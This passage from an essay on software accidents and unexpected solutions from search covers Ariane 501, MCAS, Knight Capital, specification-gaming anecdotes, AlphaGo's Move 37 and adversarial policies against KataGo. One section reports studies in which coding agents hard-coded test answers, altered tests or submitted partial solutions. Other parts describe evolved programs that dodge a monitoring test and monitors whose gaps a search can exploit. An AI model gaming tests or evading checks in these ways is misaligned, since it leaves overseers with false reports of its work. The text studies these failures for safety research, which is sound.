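The units ran almost the same software as those on the earlier Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight. On Ariane 4, this let engineers restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

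This leftover code calculated a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 has a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the quantity exceeded that limit. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, its boosters broke away, and the self-destruct system destroyed it.

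Engineers had analysed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that later overflowed, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those values small. Protecting all seven would also have used more computing power, and they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent.

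On Ariane 4, the values had stayed small. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables. Someone had identified the danger, but the reason for ignoring it was true only of Ariane 4. That rocket's record was good evidence of how the software behaved on its own trajectory, but almost none of how it would behave at velocities the rocket never reached.

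The backup didn't help, because both units ran the same program. Two copies are a good defence against random breakdowns, since both are unlikely to break at once, but they will make the same mistake given the same input. The Inquiry Board thought the project had assumed software was correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming it was faulty until shown to be correct. It also concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the problem.

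### One command and two crashes

The flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX included a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It essentially issued one command, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

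The rule behind the command was also simple. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could reverse this with switches on their control columns. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the tail again. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and on both flights the sensor it used gave false readings.

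A list of the commands a system can give does not show how often the system will repeat them. A single MCAS movement of 2.5 degrees was manageable, but the Lion Air pilots had to counter MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

Boeing had considered that MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, might move the plane's stabiliser when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the company's safety assessment in 2019 and found that Boeing had tested such movements in a simulator and assumed that pilots would recognise and correct them promptly. Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause these movements and also set off several other cockpit warnings. As with Ariane, the engineers had identified the harmful behaviour but were wrong about the conditions in which it would occur.

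The outcome depended heavily on the people on board. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS acted again.

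Boeing's later redesign left MCAS with the same single command but limited when and how strongly it may act. The new version compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show a steep angle, and cannot move the tail further than the pilots can overcome by pulling on the column. Any gain in safety therefore came from these limits.

### Rules that interact

In 2011, two booksellers' pricing rules, each harmless alone, combined badly on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology, cost more than $1.7 million. He followed the prices for several days and inferred the rules. About once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, probably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook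 didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed a margin.

Let p be bordeebook's price on one day. Profnath then charges 0.9983p, and bordeebook answers with

1.270589 × 0.9983p ≈ 1.2684p.

After n rounds, a starting price of p becomes p × 1.2684^n. It grows by about 27 per cent a day and doubles roughly every three days, without limit. If bordeebook had started at $40, its price would have reached about $431 after ten rounds, $50,000 after thirty and $24 million after 56. The real prices fit this formula closely. Bordeebook's price was $2,198,177.95 on 8 April. Ten rounds at the more exact rate of 1.268429 give about $23.7 million, and the price on 18 April was $23,698,655.93, its peak. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because a person had looked at it.

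The price grows forever if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. Neither seller could have found the problem by studying its own rule, because charging 1.270589 times a competitor's price is sensible if that price stays fixed. Someone who knew both rules could have worked out the result in a minute, but nobody was in charge of both.

The $23 million price did little harm, because it was only an offer and nobody bought the book. The trading firm Knight Capital had no such protection, because its software sent orders straight to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the software lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set out the causes in an order of October 2013.

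Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function for doing this, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once the small orders added up to the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 its engineers wrote a new function and reused Power Peg's old flag to activate it. They installed the new code on seven servers but forgot the eighth.

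When the market opened, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Because its counter no longer worked, Power Peg kept sending small orders for customers whose orders were already complete. The system made more than four million trades in response to 212 customer orders. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was correctly installed, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

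The harmful behaviour was a simple loop with nothing to stop it, and a single test of Power Peg after 2005 would have revealed it. Knight never ran one because it did not intend to use Power Peg again. The SEC also found that before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had a limit on the size of positions in the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders.

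### Errors in what the software was supposed to do

These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. In 1993 the computer scientist Robyn Lutz made a more systematic study of 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Most of the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because the programmers misunderstood how the software would interact with the rest of the system. Simple slips inside one module of code were rare.

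Lutz looked at errors found in the later stages of testing, when engineers put the parts together. Programmers had probably corrected many of their coding mistakes by then, so her figures may overstate the share of errors that come from requirements. But the later errors matter more for safety, because mistakes that programmers catch early don't cause accidents.

In a 2004 study of five spacecraft accidents, including Ariane 501, Leveson found poor or missing specifications, reuse of software without a proper safety analysis, and unrealistic testing. Another of the five was the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Its software probably registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and turned off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the legs could produce such a signal, but the software requirements didn't include the instruction to ignore it.

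Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. That makes the Therac-25 an odd standard example of a software accident, because coding errors played a part in it. Leveson and Turner had already called it fairly unusual for that reason. But "flawed requirements" is a broad category, since after almost any accident someone can name a requirement that would have prevented it. The Ariane failure could be classed as a coding error because of the unprotected conversion, or as a requirements error because of the missing trajectory. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the Board concluded there were errors in both specification and design.

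Even with that reservation, the pattern changes what we can conclude from premise 2. When a requirement is flawed, the engineers may know exactly what their program does in every situation they have described, but they are wrong about which situations will occur or what the program should do in them. A complete list of the program's responses doesn't correct either mistake, just as the toaster's designer could know all about the heating element and still not think of the cloth.

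Leveson adds that in every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used a probability calculation to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. The calculation had usually dismissed the sequence of events that later occurred. If she is right, people often identify the dangerous behaviour in advance and then decide it is too unlikely to worry about.

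### The accidents that did not happen

All of this evidence comes from failures, so it does not show that listing dangerous behaviours is useless. Suppose one team lists 1,000 dangerous behaviours in its machine and removes 995 of them, while another team builds a simpler machine with only five and lists none. If every remaining danger causes an accident, investigators will write five reports about each machine. The two sets of reports will look alike, even though the first team's list prevented 995 accidents.

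The Ariane project probably resembled the first team. The Inquiry Board says that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures. Four of the seven variables at risk had protection because somebody had listed them. We can't learn from accident reports whether any of the four would have overflowed without it. Testers found most of the errors in Lutz's data before they could cause an accident, so the data show that engineers do catch dangerous behaviour before a launch. But they don't show how much of that behaviour would have caused harm otherwise.

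Comparing accident rates before and after a change gets closer to the answer. Leveson gives the example of SUBSAFE, a safety programme that the US Navy created after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Before then, the Navy had lost one submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years, it lost none that were in the programme. This is impressive evidence that careful engineering prevents accidents. But SUBSAFE included many measures, and submarines changed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the improvement to lists of possible behaviour in particular.

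Reports also depend on someone noticing the accident. After a patient in Yakima was burned in December 1985, AECL assured the staff that their machine could not have caused the burn. The staff recorded the cause as unknown and looked again only after another overdose a year later. The Therac-20 blew fuses without injuring anyone, and nobody investigated until patients had died on the newer Therac-25.

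### Other reasons for a good record

An ordinary lift has rules that an engineer has checked, a limited range of commands, mechanical brakes, people nearby and a slow pace. We can't tell from its good record which of these keeps passengers safe, because all are present at once. Accidents are more informative because some safeguard was missing, and we can sometimes compare them with a similar case where it was present. Such comparisons suggest five explanations for the good record of older automation. More than one may be true, and how much weight each deserves is partly a statistical question.

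Engineers' knowledge of what the machines would do may explain part of the safety record. Leveson supports this for older electromechanical systems, which engineers could test almost exhaustively. They could remove design errors before anyone used the machine, leaving only wear as a cause of failure. Software made such testing much harder. The Therac-25 was not an intelligent system, but its program was already too complex for its inspector to be confident about it. The explanation therefore probably applies best to machines simpler than the ones in these reports.

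The machines may also have had too little authority to do much harm. The booksellers' rules and Knight's router both ran out of control, but the rules could only display a price, while the router could spend the firm's money. If so, a learned system with equally little authority would also do little harm, whether or not anybody understood its policy.

The clearest comparison in the record is between the Therac-20, which had independent physical interlocks, and the Therac-25, which did not. Both machines had the same fault, but it killed people only on the Therac-25. Nobody had listed the behaviour in advance for either machine. A physical interlock can work without anyone foreseeing what the software will do, but somebody must know which physical condition is dangerous and be able to detect it, which is easier for a radiation beam than for a bad trade.

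People often step in when automation fails, as the crew did on the evening before the Lion Air crash, but they are not a dependable safeguard. The operator in Tyler pressed the key to proceed because she saw nothing on her screen that suggested she shouldn't. Knight's staff increased the firm's losses. In the Überlingen collision of 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their collision-avoidance system.

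Finally, many older machines were slow enough for people to correct them, but some were not. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, and the first overdose in Tyler was over in less than a second. The price of the fly book took three days to double, so the sellers had weeks to check it before it passed a million dollars, but apparently neither did.

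## Case reports: solutions that designers did not expect

Most of the evidence about unexpected solutions from search consists of researchers' own stories, because a simulated robot that falls over when it should walk does not prompt an investigation and a report, as a crash or an overdose does. Two groups have collected these stories.

### Two collections

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compiled the first collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by asking researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for first-hand anecdotes. They received 90 submissions and published 32 stories, with their submitters as co-authors. Digital evolution is a form of search in which a program scores a population of candidates, such as circuits, robot bodies or pieces of code, with a formula called a fitness function. The program makes altered copies of the high scorers, drops most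 of the others, and repeats this for many generations.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started the second collection in April 2018 by merging several older lists, including one by Lehman and colleagues, into a spreadsheet of about 30 examples. Anyone can submit an example, and she checks that it is specification gaming and not just a surprising solution. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 74 lines including headers, or roughly 70 examples if each takes one line.

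The first collection is broader. Some of its stories are about badly chosen fitness functions or software bugs, but 16 of its 27 headings cover solutions that were better than expected or resembled something in nature. In one experiment, researchers wanted to find the fastest way for a simulated six-legged robot to walk for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the search found a solution in which it turned onto its back and walked on its elbows.

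### Four evolved solutions

GenProg repairs a faulty program by evolving altered versions of it and scoring each one by how many of the user's tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg found a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers to be out of order. No human programmer would need to be told that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, but the tests did not check for this.

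Other GenProg experiments went wrong in similar ways. When the fitness function compared a program's output with target files, one version deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited programs' processor time, some versions slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. Lehman and colleagues report that better fitness functions or bans on particular behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all of these cases.

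In the second case, students in a 1997 AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most of the programs looked ahead through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network that could output enormous coordinates for its next move. Versions that played a move extremely far away won many games because opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. A program that stores every square would need to store a trillion of them to include a move a million squares across and a million squares up.

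In the third case, Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of it, which had 1,800 yes/no settings. He wanted a circuit that would tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but the circuit had none, and its cells react in a few billionths of a second, whereas a single cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times as long. The experiment worked as follows:

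1. A computer generated 50 random sets of settings.
2. It loaded each set into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It kept the best set and bred 49 more, mostly from high scorers, changing an average of 2.7 settings in each at random.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

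The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input was. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 Thompson could see no errors on an oscilloscope. There are about 10^542 possible combinations of the settings, and the experiment had tried at most 250,000.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so the circuit diagram implied they could not affect it, but holding them constant made the circuit work less well. He suspected that they acted through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant its cells to perform logic, but the fitness function measured a voltage from the physical chip, so any physical effect that improved the voltage could be part of the solution.

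The circuit depended on its surroundings, but less than some retellings suggest. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that occurred during its evolution, and made occasional errors when he heated or cooled it further. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

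In the fourth case, Paul Layzell tried to use ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25 kilohertz. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the rate, but Layzell wanted to do without one. Randomly connected transistors rarely oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the evolution started.

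*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that 10 of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, and the signal stayed steady for the two milliseconds that the equipment sampled it. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

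Layzell's circuits became radios, like the transistors in Arbital's imagined tic-tac-toe program, because the equipment scored them by what they did in a real room. Nobody could have discovered this from a description of the intended design. A simulation of Layzell's oscillators failed to oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance that he and Bird expected in the hardware. A model checker working from the circuit diagram of Thompson's chip would have treated the unconnected cells as irrelevant.

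### Rules of thumb and a war game

Search can also produce surprises without neural networks or artificial evolution. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, searched using heuristics, or rules of thumb about which ideas are worth trying. Lenat wrote the first ones by hand, and the program could modify them and add new ones. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players build imaginary warships within a budget and fight each other. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own* explains that a program that tried every possible fleet would have spent most of its time on nonsense, so Eurisko had to learn which designs were promising.

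Eurisko's fleet won easily. Most of the other finalists had about 20 agile ships, each with one huge gun. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a hobby forum post by collins355, lists 96 ships in the winning fleet, 75 of them armoured missile ships of a single design with low agility. The organisers changed the rules, but Lenat won again in 1982, partly because the new rules let a fleet destroy its own ships.

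It is unclear how much of this the program did. The Alicia Patterson Foundation says the program had "some help from its inventor". According to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and even that probably overstated the share of the software, which he was trying to promote. Eurisko is therefore better evidence of what a person can find with a search program than of what such a program can find alone. In either case, the tournament's organisers had written all the rules and did not expect the fleet that won.

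### Two learned game players

In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. It never finished the race, and its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

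Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described another example in 2019, a simulated game of hide-and-seek between two teams. The hiders scored +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no points for doing so. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six strategies:

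1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders locked the ramps in place far from the shelter before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked all the boxes as well.

Agents could ride boxes because the simulator let them move a box while standing on it, which the researchers had not foreseen. But the agents still got better at hiding and finding, which was the aim of the game. Only the boat clearly failed to do what its designers wanted.

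### How often it happens

We can't tell from these stories how common such solutions are. The 90 submissions to Lehman and colleagues could have come from 200 experiments, in which case nearly half produced a surprise, or from 20,000, in which case fewer than one in 200 did. People submit the stories they remember best, and the editors then chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. But surprises are also underreported, because researchers who fix a bad fitness function usually publish only the experiment that worked. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but they did not conduct one.

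Since 2025, several groups have measured how often language models exploit flaws in their tasks, usually called reward hacking, and have counted the normal attempts as well. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. On the 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex wrote answers to particular tests into its code once, Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI altered the testing procedure once. On the other nine problems, where the tests were faulty or rejected some correct answers, Codex wrote in test answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

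Claude Code also submitted partial solutions to 21 per cent of the clear problems, such as code that solves small cases and returns a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues class these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Claude Code's rate is therefore about 2 per cent without the partial solutions and 23 per cent with them.

Other studies report very different rates of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all 2025 models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of their verdicts. This figure was 82.5 per cent for one kind of task and 16.3 per cent for another. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui chose 20 difficult tasks and found that nearly every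 model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out.

Averaging these figures would make little sense. A study that plants shortcuts measures how readily a model takes one, but ordinary work may contain far fewer. Difficult tasks also make shortcuts more attractive, because honest attempts often fail. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all the models they tested. The rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, but those models all faced the same problems, and the newer ones may cheat only on harder problems.

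A model's attempts within a session are not independent either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games with a built-in exploit and could remember earlier games. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Several honest games at the start of a session are therefore weak evidence that the model will play later games honestly.

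### Why the older cases did little harm

The older surprises were nearly all harmless because they happened in simulations, in games or on a workbench, where the worst result was a wasted experiment or a lost tournament. AlphaGo is also harmless because it only plays Go.

People usually noticed the problem quickly, because a score was suspiciously good or a video showed something absurd. But a collection of anecdotes cannot include solutions that nobody noticed. One of the stories shows how a search can get past a test meant to catch it. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the system after every mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to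 stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs vary as they did in the main environment. Programs evolved that used the faster method only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing. He solved the problem only when he began tracking their speed in the main environment.

Several of the stories involve solutions that scored well only because of a bug in a simulator. Real physics has no such bugs, but an engineer who trusts the false score can still do harm. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied such large forces that a number in the simulator became too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot. If someone had installed the software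 on a real ship because of its score, it might have torn an aircraft apart.

### The safety engineers' reading

In November 2018, engineers discussed AI safety on a mailing list about safety-critical systems. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, objected in *AI and safety* (Ladkin, 2018) that typical topics in the field had no stated connection to harm to people, property or the environment. He suspected that the field was about reliability rather than safety. By that standard, a boat that goes round in circles on a screen is not a safety problem.

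*AI and safety* (Morgan, 2018) quotes a message in which Dariusz Walter considered a database of unexpected AI solutions and found them reliable and even ingenious. They had exposed gaps in the rules and in the descriptions of the environment but, as far as he could tell, had broken no stated rule. To show what this could mean for safety, he imagined a rule that defined harm as a change in a person's temperature, measured by a thermal sensor. Under that rule, a dead body in a slow cooker on the right setting would count as unharmed. Matthew Squair recalled Leveson's advice to judge safety by what people want rather than what they specify, which can always be wrong. Rob Alexander added that the problem was not restricted to machine learning, or even to software.

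The accidents with hand-coded systems support Alexander. The Mars Polar Lander's requirements left out the instruction to ignore a jolt from the legs, much as the sorting tests left out the instruction to keep the numbers. But a gap in hand-coded software causes harm only when circumstances happen to trigger it. Ariane's unprotected conversion did no damage on Ariane 4, for example, because the number stayed small. Feldt's search found its overflow almost at once because overflowing produced a perfect score. The danger from a gap in a hand-coded system depends on how often the triggering situation occurs, but in a system that searches, it also depends on how much the gap improves the score and how hard it is to find. A long period in which a gap did no harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety once a system starts searching.

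Closing one gap may also lead the search to another. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their model of the forces between the atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model to prevent this, but the next solution broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The GenProg researchers' corrections were more successful, so patching can work, but nobody can know in advance how many patches a system will need.

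Walter's reading fits the newer language models less well. In some of the *BAITBENCH* runs, the prompt supplied the missing requirement by drawing attention to the validity of the results, but this lowered the rate of reward hacking by only about 6 percentage points. A lift follows the rules in its program unless something is broken, whereas a language model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt.

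The engineers also discussed safeguards. Ladkin wanted developers to show that using a neural network in a particular part of a system carried an acceptable risk, which for aircraft controls means a probability of around 10^-9. He thought this might be possible for a network that had finished training, but not for one that kept learning in use. Bennett (2018), in *AI and safety*, suggested using AI to generate harsh tests for safety systems, while keeping those systems as simple as possible. Morgan proposed simple rule-based software that would continually check whether necessary conditions held during a flight. For example, it could compare the remaining fuel with the flight plan, which might have warned the crew of Air Transat flight 236 early, before the plane ran out of fuel over the Atlantic.

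A check of this kind can have a fixed set of behaviours even if the system it monitors does not. But the check is also a specification and may have gaps. If developers reward a system for passing the check during training, the search may find those gaps, just as Ofria's programs evolved to pass his test. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving the check out of the training score.

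## Experiments in games: fixed rules and unexpected play

Games are a good place to study what learning and search add when a machine's commands stay the same, because the rules fix which moves are allowed. A Go program can only place a stone, pass or resign, so any surprise has to come from its policy, meaning how it chooses among those moves. Outside games, a system can also surprise people by using its surroundings. For example, an evolved circuit can pick up radio waves, and a program with access to its test files can delete them.

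### A guard with four states

Computer-controlled characters in video games often run on a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and follows written rules for moving between them. Imagine a guard in front of a vault. At every moment, the program receives three yes/no signals: whether the guard sees the player, whether it hears a noise, and whether it has finished its current task. Four states and eight combinations of signals give a table of 32 rows, which shortens to this:

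| State | What the guard does | When it changes state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Walks up and down the corridor | Chase if it sees the player; otherwise Investigate if it hears a noise |
| Investigate | Walks to the noise and looks around for ten seconds | Chase if it sees the player; otherwise Return after the ten seconds |
| Chase | Runs after the player and attacks | Return when the player has been out of sight for five seconds |
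| Return | Walks back to the corridor | Patrol when it arrives |

The player throws a stone into a side room to get past the guard, then waits. The guard searches the room, finds nobody and enters the Return state, which has no rule for seeing the player. The player can then overtake the guard in plain view and reach the vault first. The trick works every time because the program keeps no record of earlier stones.

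The designer could have found this flaw by reading the table, since in four of the eight rows for Return the guard sees the player and keeps walking. Adding one rule fixes it. The designer can also be sure that the guard will only ever patrol, investigate, chase or return.

Players don't see the table and have to work it out from what the guard does. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do this. It used 75 fixed programs, each with 29 to 443 lines of code, for five games, including poker and a contest between snakes. In each of five rounds, a model watched a hidden program play 20 opponents and could write up to five opponents of its own to force the program into revealing situations. The model then submitted a program meant to make the same choices.

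The score uses an action distance, which is 0 when two programs choose the same action and at most 1 when they differ. Let D₀ be the average distance between the hidden program and a simple starting program, and let D be the lowest average distance that the model reached. The model has then closed a share of

1 − D/D₀

of the gap. For example, going from 0.50 to 0.14 closes 72 per cent of it. That was roughly the average for the best of twelve models, GPT-5, while the weakest closed 34 per cent. The same team got closer matches from a newer model, GPT-5.5, with better tools and more time to reason, but some distance remained in every game.

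So watching even a short, fixed program is a poor substitute for reading it. The scores may also overstate how well the models did, because Rahmani and colleagues measured the distance in situations that came up in ordinary matches. Someone who watched the guard for a week without throwing a stone could predict its patrol perfectly and still not know about the gap in Return. Even so, when models had to write a program to beat the hidden one, they won more often with the imperfect reconstruction than with only the rules of the game.

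### Move 37

AlphaGo played its most famous move, Move 37, in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) describes it as a black stone in the middle of empty space on the fifth line, which felt like a mistake to the announcers and many of the Go players in the room. AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, says on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human player would ever have played it.

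The low probability came from the policy network, which had learned from human games how likely each move was. AlphaGo used these probabilities to decide which moves to explore first. For each candidate move a, the search recorded how often it had tried the move, N(a), and how good the results were on average, Q(a). It then explored the move with the highest value of Q(a) plus a bonus proportional to

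P(a) / (1 + N(a)),

where P(a) is the policy network's probability. Before the search has tried either move, one with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus 2,000 times smaller than one with a probability of 0.2. It can win only if looking ahead gives it unusually good results. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons in the same way that the move must have had a very high value to overcome its low probability.

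The one-in-ten-thousand figure therefore applies to human players. AlphaGo was far more likely to play the move, though perhaps not certain to, because its search involved some random sampling.

Move 37 was legal, as was every other surprising move in the match. The players had placed 36 stones before it, so at least 325 of the 361 points were empty. Anyone could have listed it among the possible moves, but people did not know that it was a good one.

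### How professionals played afterwards

The evidence that Go players had been overlooking good moves goes beyond one famous move. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one rated best by KataGo, a superhuman Go program that anyone can download. The smaller the difference in the estimated chance of winning, the better the move.

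They also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records, and subtracted its number from 60, because they looked only at the first 60 moves. A game that first differed from all earlier games at move 10 scored 50, and one that first differed at move 20 scored 40.

The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared. Novelty also rose sharply. Before then, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the quality index. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which closed most of the gap.

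Professionals seem to have learned something more general about the game than a set of moves memorised from the programs. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that stage nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before.

The comparison has no control group of professionals without access to the new programs, so it can't prove that the programs caused the change. But I find a coincidence hard to believe after such a long flat period. If the programs did cause it, their search found good moves that professionals had missed for decades, even though they could list every legal move, and people learned from what it found.

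KataGo was the judge of quality in this study, and KataGo has some serious weaknesses of its own.

### A superhuman program that loses to bad players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones and pass. It started with random weights and learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

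The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules for computer Go give no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The adversary had left a few stones in KataGo's large area and held a small corner with no enemy stones in it. It beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After Wang's team added a handwritten rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

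Researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, and the adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions of this kind. This nearly stopped the existing adversary, but after further training the adversary was winning again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) repeated the contest with later versions of KataGo. The table shows results against several versions, and its last two rows come from the 2024 study.

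| Version of KataGo | Positions it examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | None | 100% of 1,048 |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| Without the passing rule | 10 million | 72% of 50 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% of 400 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
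| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

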